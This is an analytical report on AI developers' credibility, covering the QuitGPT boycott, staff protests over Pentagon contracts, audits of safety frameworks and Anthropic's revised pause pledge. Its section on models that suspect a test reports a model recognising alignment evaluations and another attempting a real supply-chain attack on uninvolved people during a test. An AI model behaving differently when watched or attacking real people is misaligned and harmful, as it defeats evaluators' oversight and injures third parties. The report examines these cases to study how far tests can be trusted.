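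The campaign's count had risen to four million by June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The article says the campaign based the figure on website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data". One person can share many posts, and if the app data are estimates like Sensor Tower's, they may include people already counted through signatures or shares.

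The most useful figure may be the organisers' claim of more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, made in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*. Nobody has verified it. If it is right, about 4 in 1,000 of OpenAI's paying consumers cancelled, which is in the same range as the other estimates here and far fewer than "millions".

### Other reasons to leave that week

According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, QuitGPT began as a protest against political donations by OpenAI's leadership and the company's government work, including an immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the main donation was $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund, and that people on social media were still citing it as a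 reason to leave ChatGPT after the Pentagon deal.

Anthropic had also been advertising against ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reports that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Claude then stayed in the top ten until the Pentagon dispute helped it reach first place. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs by Sensor Tower's rival Apptopia, credits Claude's success largely to a better product and paid campaigns to attract installs, and notes that the app had been climbing steadily since late January.

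Adverts and product improvements can explain a month of steady climbing much better than deletions nearly quadrupling overnight. The war is harder to rule out as a cause, because the United States attacked Iran on the same Saturday. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was in the news and the war had not begun, and ChatGPT's rose by 14%. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday, after OpenAI's announcement. So the refusal seems to have helped Claude before the war could have, but the timing of ChatGPT's losses fits both the contract and the war.

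Euronews (2026) reports that QuitGPT's recommended replacements included Gemini and Claude, whose developers had both won Pentagon awards in 2025, as OpenAI had. Lee found that Gemini's US downloads rose by 9% a day around the deal, against a usual 2%. If dislike of military work had been the main motive, Gemini would have been an odd choice, unless users didn't know about Google's contract, and many probably didn't.

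Some users did give a reason closer to hypocrisy. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they accused OpenAI of opportunism because Sam Altman had supported Anthropic's stand shortly before signing the deal Anthropic had rejected. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been trying to calm things down but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

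Some critics of military chatbots also criticised Anthropic. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Amodei had "caused this mess" by overselling what the technology could do. She wants government agencies to stop using generative AI to control weapons because it makes too many mistakes. She therefore agrees with one of Anthropic's red lines but distrusts the company, and app data cannot show that combination of views.

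### The following months

Claude kept far more of its gain than a short-lived protest would explain, and ChatGPT continued to grow worldwide. The US figures below are Apptopia's estimates, some of them as reported in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*.

| 2026 | Claude's monthly downloads | Claude's share of daily chatbot-app users | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
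| January | 0.67 million | 1.4% | 41.8% |
| March | 7.42 million | about 10% | 38.7% |
| September | 3.26 million | 14.9% | 30.7% |

Claude's downloads fell by more than half after March but were still almost five times their January level. The set of apps used to calculate the shares may have changed over the year, so the September figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

ChatGPT's share of daily users in the US was falling well before the contract. According to Apptopia's March brief, it fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month. Most of that loss went to Google's Gemini. In March, the month of the boycott, Apptopia recorded a further fall of about 3 points, while ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8%. The month of the Pentagon deal is therefore hard to pick out from the share of daily users alone.

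Many new Claude users kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia estimated that 65.8% of Claude's US users were also using ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers on mobile. However, Big Technology cites an Apptopia estimate that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next month. NDTV Profit reports that Sensor Tower's equivalent estimate is about 5%.

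Growth abroad is another reason to doubt that the dispute was the main cause of Claude's rise. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* cites Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's monthly users rose about fourfold worldwide between December 2025 and May 2026, from 60 million to 245 million, and more than fivefold in India, from 13 million to 72 million. A clause in an American defence contract seems unlikely to explain the faster growth in India. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower attributes the growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and developers than to any single event.

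ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May. The contract probably drove some American users away from OpenAI in March and gave Claude a lot of free publicity, which won it lasting customers because the product was good.

### Staff protests before 2026

Employees once had more success than the boycott. In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 staff signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned, before Google gave in. Only a small share of the staff had signed, but Google was competing hard for a small number of machine-learning specialists and the contract was small, so it had little to lose by agreeing.

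The victory was limited. Maven carried on with other suppliers, and the weapons pledge that the protest had won lasted less than seven years.

Companies responded more harshly to protests over Israeli contracts. Google and Amazon staff objected to the two companies' 2021 cloud contract with Israel. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices, and it kept the contract. Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2025 for disrupting company events and occupying its president's office, a few weeks before it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The protesters had pressed management on the issue for months, but the evidence came from the Guardian's reporting, so it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision.

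### Letters, a court brief and a resignation

In late February 2026, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the demands the Pentagon was making of Anthropic. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief to the California court. Both groups sided with a competitor against their employers' customer. Both companies still agreed to supply the classified networks.

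The most senior person to resign over the deal was Caitlin Kalinowski, who announced on 7 March that she was leaving OpenAI. She had led its hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, according to Oreskovic (2026) in Fortune. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her more modestly as a member of technical staff working on robotics and hardware, and reports that she resigned on "principle".

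Kalinowski did not object to defence work as such. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and autonomous killing were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also expressed deep respect for Altman. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* describes her complaint as one about governance.

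Kalinowski thought OpenAI had not made this decision carefully, and Altman said publicly that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement. Haste is a narrower charge than bad faith, but it may do more damage to safety claims, because a developer that promises careful decisions about dangerous uses should be able to show that it made this one carefully.

### What insiders know and users don't

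People who delete ChatGPT after reading about the contract usually know only what was in the news. A hundred thousand deletions based on the same few articles are good evidence of how the public feels, but they add almost nothing to what an outsider already knows about whether OpenAI will keep its word.

An employee may know who took part in a decision, how long it took and what objections management heard, so a single resignation can tell outsiders something new. It is also a costlier signal in Spence's sense, since a well-paid engineer normally gives up more by resigning than a user does by changing apps. That loss was smaller for a senior AI engineer in 2026, who could expect offers from several rivals, including the one whose stand she admired. How much an employee knows also depends on her job. Kalinowski ran hardware and robotics, so she may have seen less of the classified contract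 than a lawyer who worked on it. The staff with security clearances who know the most are also the least free to speak.

Selection distorts both kinds of evidence. The users who left were the ones who had heard about the deal, and in the polls, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. Some users who stayed will have disliked the contract but kept a tool they needed for work. Some who deleted the app already wanted to leave because of the adverts or Brockman's donation, and the Pentagon deal only prompted them to act.

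Among employees, the bias can run in either direction. OpenAI hired many of its early staff while it banned military work, so they may have been unusually likely to object when it lifted the ban. Later recruits knew about the military work when they joined. As objectors leave and people who don't mind replace them, employees object less openly, even if the military work becomes more controversial. Fear also keeps people quiet, especially those whose visas depend on the job, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 can't have encouraged anyone to speak up, whatever the reason for it. When 300 employees sign a letter, the number who object may therefore be 300 or thousands.

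*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 931,640 Reddit posts to identify 3,312 actions against AI that people had discussed or taken. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted the collection of training data, mostly by artists' methods such as altering images so that models learn the wrong thing from them. Reddit's anti-AI groups formed largely around art and "slop", so they can't represent the public, but the protest over the Pentagon deal was evidently not typical of what AI's opponents do.

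### Firms that don't mind

Outside the best-known laboratories, the people who run AI companies were much more relaxed about military work. In a survey, Bowne asked decision-makers whether their company was comfortable with the Pentagon using its product for lethal purposes. Of the 110 who answered, about 65% agreed at least somewhat, 25% were neutral and 11% disagreed. More of them (76%) trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, so the prospect of lethal use did make some difference. Bowne concludes that the objections behind Google's exit from Maven do not necessarily represent the industry.

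Bowne's respondents answered for their companies, so the figures describe managers, not the engineers who sign letters. Firms friendly to the Pentagon were also more likely to take part, so the 65% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The question did not distinguish weapons controlled by soldiers from those that choose their own targets. Bowne cites a separate survey of technologists, including some in Silicon Valley, who were significantly more comfortable with military AI under soldiers' supervision than with fully autonomous systems. Kalinowski and the signatories of the 2026 letter were asking for something close to that supervision, so they may disagree with Bowne's managers less than the headline figures suggest.

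Bowne also interviewed 15 of the respondents. Several worried about lethal uses mainly because the public might think badly of the company. He judged this more a business concern than an ethical one. One interviewee from a large company told him, "Everybody wants national security; not a lot of people want war."

Some suppliers expected a Pentagon contract to make customers trust them more. An interviewee at a large business-software company valued the Pentagon above a commercial client paying the same amount, because Pentagon approval is a security credential that helps sell the company's other products. A start-up's chief executive would accept very low margins on defence work for the same reason. Business customers who want a supplier to keep their data safe may well see a defence tie as evidence of competence, whereas the people who deleted ChatGPT were judging OpenAI's integrity.

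## Audits that score companies against their own promises

The people who deleted ChatGPT or resigned from OpenAI were reacting to one decision. Researchers have also scored developers line by line against their published promises. Most of this scoring ignores military work, so it can help test whether defence contracts go with a general carelessness about promises. If they do, the companies with the most defence work should also score badly on testing, security and disclosure.

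### Promises too vague to break

A company can easily keep a promise that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much twelve companies committed to in the safety frameworks they published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit.

The audit used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. One criterion is that a framework should state the most risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for covering it partially, 50% for covering it moderately, and so on up to 100%. "We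 may consider" scores lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best clause any company has already published on each criterion, which makes it hard to argue that such clauses are impossible to write.

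Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company could raise its score by promising more and doing nothing. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it keeps about a third of its promises. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual technical report. Its draft framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

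G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework, so G42 had advice from people who think much as the graders do. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and still had not done so. They received no score, so the audit leaves out the clearest breach of the Seoul promise.

### Evidence that companies kept their word

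*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to checking companies' conduct against their promises. In 2023, fifteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments that the White House had sought, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy and run.

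Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. Two of the researchers separately judged all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. On average, a company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four (13%).

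The team counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, so a company that guards its weights well but tells nobody gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, 17%, and companies also have the best reason to be secretive about it. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so a company can publish useful information about its security without helping thieves.

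The 17% figure for weight security is uncertain, because the paper's table of scores gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, the Pentagon contractor, which has all three points for weight security in the table but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Palantir's overall score is 47% with those points and 37% without them.

Companies earned some other points too easily. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images met those indicators automatically. Meta got the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also aren't evidence that the promises changed anything, since a company might have run the same tests without making any promise.

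Many large American companies, not only AI developers, disclose little about AI safety. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, by the nonprofit Just Capital, which rates such companies, reports what 1,002 of them had disclosed by August 2026 on nine AI subjects, such as human oversight and preventing harm. Nearly half (498) had disclosed nothing on any of the nine, and only Salesforce had covered them all. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce 50%. Just Capital looked mainly for a policy on each subject, while Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that a company had acted, so a company with a full set of policies can easily do well on Just Capital's measure and only moderately on theirs.

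### How often promises change without notice

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. OpenAI dropped its ban on military work without announcing it, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers make similar changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

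A commitment here is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording with the same force isn't material.

Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, and put every material change into one of three categories:

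- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's 2026 framework replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and Meta's list of changes says so.
- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or its general type, without saying how it changed. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the number, and the company's post said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
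- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling "external research and government access" to its models. This became a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items on OpenAI's list of changes mentions it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the silent ones and P the partially announced ones, then:

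- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252 of 392), while the lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118 of 392).

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision and so has no rate. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

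Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If 173 new commitments are also counted, these 230 make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu counts a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

By the strict standard, companies are less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. Their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard the figures are 33% and 30%, which is no real difference. So companies seem to mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are vaguer about how the promise changed. That might be deliberate, or the people who write these accounts may simply describe a revision by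 its themes.

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. A change shown in a redline is not silent, although readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the February 2026 version that changed its pause pledge. It explained that change openly, in an account of some 14,000 words, but by the strict standard it failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of the 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first revision, in October 2024, softened a promise to pause into a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

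These numbers depend on many small judgements about wording. An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed and corrected part of it. Other runs and other Claude models repeated some of the coding as a check, but no second person coded anything independently. Using Claude to grade Anthropic is awkward, though Anthropic's largest revision scored slightly worse than average.

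Telling the three categories apart is a bigger problem. Zhu gave two other Claude models a sample of 50 coded commitments, 33 of which were changes in one of the three categories. On those 33, the models agreed with Zhu's codes less often than researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is safer to quote, as long as readers know that it counts vague mentions as silence. It is 49% when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment.

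### The index that grades military use

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and assigned a letter grade for each area, and the Institute averaged the grades.

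Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the table and a C+ in the text because it is 0.02 points short of a C+. Google DeepMind got a C with 2.01. Meta got a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

This edition was the first to include an indicator on military use, which it listed under current harms. The indicator covers both how much a company does for armed forces and what rules and safeguards it applies, so it is unclear whether a company with many contracts and strict limits should score higher than one with few contracts and no limits.

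The index has no separate grade for military use. The reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, criticising the company's "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to the Minab school strike, but crediting it with "good hard red lines". Anthropic still got the best mark for current harms, a B−. It is also the only company that the index advises to set stronger safeguards for military use. xAI, which has promoted its military work without stating any limits, got no such advice. It failed on current harms, but the reviewers' stated reason was Grok's sexualised images of people, including minors.

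The military use indicator can hardly have affected the overall ranking. If every indicator under current harms had counted equally, it would have made up 1/54 of the total, and going from the worst possible mark to the best would have raised a company's score by 0.08 points. Anthropic finished 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI and about two points ahead of xAI.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, presents the index as a way of putting reputational pressure on companies. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the Institute's worries. Some of the 37 indicators also reflect its outlook. Companies get credit for answering its survey, for example, and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated can therefore lose marks for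 its opinions. Harsh reviewers alone would lower every company's grade, so the ranking changes only if the indicators suit some companies better than others.

Mistral made this complaint to Axios, saying that the index penalises open models, whose users can decide how to adapt them and add the safety controls they need. It also sees a risk in a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point on at least one indicator, which concerns preventing customers from removing safeguards through further training, because a developer that releases its weights can do little about that. But such a developer can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while offering its models for download and as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. Mistral also did not answer the Institute's survey.

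### Whether defence suppliers score worse

The table compares the four audits for the Western developers in the index, plus Microsoft. For Anthropic and Google, the third column combines two revisions.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Material changes not identified (strict) | Index score, 2026 | Won a 2025 Pentagon award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 62% | 2.66 | yes |
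| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 57% | 2.28 | yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 63% | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 67% | 1.32 | no |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 86% | not graded | no |
| xAI | not a signatory | 16% | no account published | 0.65 | yes |
| Mistral | not a signatory | no framework | no framework | 0.33 | no |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues scored the same eight companies and ranked them very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind on the quality of its framework and lower in every other column. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

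This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditors all read much the same public documents and reward companies that publish a lot, so a company with a large policy department would do well in every audit. The Institute also borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks grade. If published documents make a company look better than it is, the audits will probably all overrate it.

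Companies with more defence work score better in the Institute's index, if defence work is measured by the 2025 Pentagon awards. The four winners average 1.90 and the other five companies 0.77. But the Pentagon chose America's most advanced developers, which also have the most resources for safety work, and three of the other five companies are Chinese and could not have won. The remaining two, Meta and Mistral, also have military customers, so the index includes no Western developer without defence ties to compare the others with.

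The answer looks different when companies are grouped by whether they have set their own limits on military work. xAI and Mistral, which never ruled out any of it, both failed, but so did DeepSeek, which doesn't acknowledge doing any. Companies that accept few limits on military use may also accept few elsewhere, but all three were founded in 2023, so their youth explains the pattern just as well.

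The White House audit includes Palantir and Scale AI, for which defence is a much larger part of the business. They scored between 37% and 47%, depending on whether one uses the text or the table, against an average of 53%. But the eight companies that signed in the same round averaged only 45%. Several of them barely develop models, and Wang and colleagues concede that promises about model weights made little sense for such firms.

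Changes in grades over time are no clearer. The Institute's previous edition came out in winter 2025, before the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks. OpenAI and xAI have since dropped a grade and signed agreements. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also dropped without doing any Pentagon work, while Google signed and kept its C. The Institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, which could account for small changes in grades.

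Defence work doesn't rule out a comparatively good record on safety promises, since Anthropic came top, or nearly so, while its models were running on classified networks. xAI's record shows that a Pentagon contract doesn't guarantee one either. But nine companies are too few to establish a typical effect. A correlation would have to reach about 0.67 before researchers could distinguish it from chance by the usual standard, and they would still need to separate the effect of defence work from those of size, age and nationality. A better study would follow each company's framework over time and check whether it weakened faster after a defence contract. Zhu has published the data on revisions that such a study would need.

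### Models that suspect a test

All these audits depend on the companies' own tests. Stelling and colleagues credit a company for promising to run them, and the Institute's reviewers credit it for reporting them well. None of the auditors tested models for dangerous abilities themselves, and the Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Even an honest report of a well-run test supports the claim that a model is safe only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

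In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is much weaker evidence of its aims.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then raises the observer's belief that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It would pass about 97% of the time, so a pass would raise the observer's belief only to 51%. This is a worst case, because a model can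 consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Outsiders don't know how close to the worst case Mythos 5.2 is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's own figures. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, since a model can think about a possible test without acting on the thought. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, by how much, or even in which direction. The company deserves credit for publishing a number that weakens its own evidence, but readers can't tell from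 it how far to discount the test results.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people uninvolved in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

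Bad test results are still informative, but good ones have lost some of their value because a model may recognise that it is being tested. This matters most where tests are almost the only evidence. Anthropic cannot see what Claude does on the Pentagon's classified networks after delivery, so it has to judge the model's behaviour there largely from tests.

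## Case evidence: pause pledges, dissent and outside enforcement

A developer writes its own safety framework and runs most of its own tests, so neither is good evidence of what it will do when keeping a safety promise would mean losing money, time or its lead over rivals. Past occasions when it faced that choice are better evidence. By Spence's reasoning, such an occasion is informative only if a sincere developer and an insincere one would have acted differently.

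### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains those words, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

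Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set itself public safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry now include security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

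Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, until its own are as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to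 make a joint slowdown possible.

The argument still depends on how much Anthropic reduces the risk from other developers, which nobody knows. Suppose the others would create a 5% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stopped, and Anthropic's own models add 1 percentage point. Continuing to develop models lowers the total risk only if Anthropic's research and example take more than 1 point off the risk from the others. People who put that reduction at 2 points and people who put it at half a point will therefore disagree about whether the company should stop. Williams and Freund add that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, a benefit Anthropic's argument leaves out.

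Critics respond that if a company drops a promise when it starts to constrain the company, it was never a promise. Sarah Myers West, quoted by the AI Now Institute, had understood the old policy to mean that if Anthropic's models outran its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". The pledge was weaker than that for most of the time it was in force. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", but from October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say they had never thought a pause likely, but that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and did not correct them.

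The timing slightly supports the critics' case. On 10 February, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, which could have led to a pause. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

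Anthropic also concedes that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is a problem for any pause pledge, because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the condition for pausing has been met. Anthropic argues that its old rules rewarded it for deciding that a model had not crossed the threshold.

Dropping the pledge is weak evidence for or against a developer's sincerity, because an insincere developer would drop it to avoid having to keep it, and a sincere one that believed the argument about rivals would drop it too. A sincere developer should be keener on promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on anybody else. Williams and Freund suggest two that Anthropic could have made: a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, and board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Version 3.0 contains neither, although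 the board must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

A company that thinks only collective action will work should also want binding rules for everyone, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei has asked for compulsory testing and audits. But according to a hostile Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing Congress a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law.

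### Similar clauses at other developers

Anthropic was largely following its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 makes some protections conditional on other organisations adopting similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave no more help than a rival's would not reach it.

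All four companies had made a simpler promise at the Seoul summit in 2024. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Seoul text has no exception that lets a company proceed when its competitors are careless, but each company sets its own thresholds and can write that exception into them.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check because the company has promised to disclose any use of it. If a rival released a dangerous model and OpenAI then weakened its own safeguards without disclosing it, OpenAI would have broken its word, and a whistle-blower could prove it. Nobody could prove the same of Google DeepMind, because it says only that its decision "may depend" on others.

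### Two promises in one week

Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though it could foresee the consequences. The two decisions are hard to reconcile at first, because the argument for loosening the pause pledge supports accepting the contract equally well. The Pentagon was going to get its AI from some company, and OpenAI agreed to supply it within a day. If a careful developer has to keep competing so that careless ones don't set the pace, it could equally stay on the classified network so that less careful suppliers don't replace it.

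What Anthropic stood to lose explains some of the difference. It believed that a long pause would take it out of the frontier altogether, whereas the refusal endangered a great deal of revenue but left it able to train models. The promises also have different aims. A pause pledge is supposed to make the world safer, and Anthropic can reasonably say that it fails to do so if other developers carry on. A red line is mainly a promise not to take part, so Anthropic keeps it by not supplying the model, even if another company does the work.

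It is also much easier to tell whether a company has signed a contract than whether a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic could have argued for years over whether its models had reached the threshold for a pause, but not for long over whether it had accepted "all lawful uses".

A cynic would say that Anthropic kept one promise and dropped another because the public could understand only the first. This fits 26 February, when the company faced a threatened blacklist, less well than the following weeks, when the refusal brought Claude many new users. Even if the refusal was wholly sincere, it is hardly any evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model if OpenAI were a month behind.

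### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic has slowed down several times when no pledge required it to, so losing the pledge doesn't mean it will never stop.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of its first Claude chatbot, 2022 | At least three months | Amodei's later account |
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Under a week | Bloomberg's reporting |
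| Release of Claude Mythos, 2026 | February to June | Amodei's post on X in October |
| Higher-risk training on unreleased models, 2026 | Several weeks | A company blog post |
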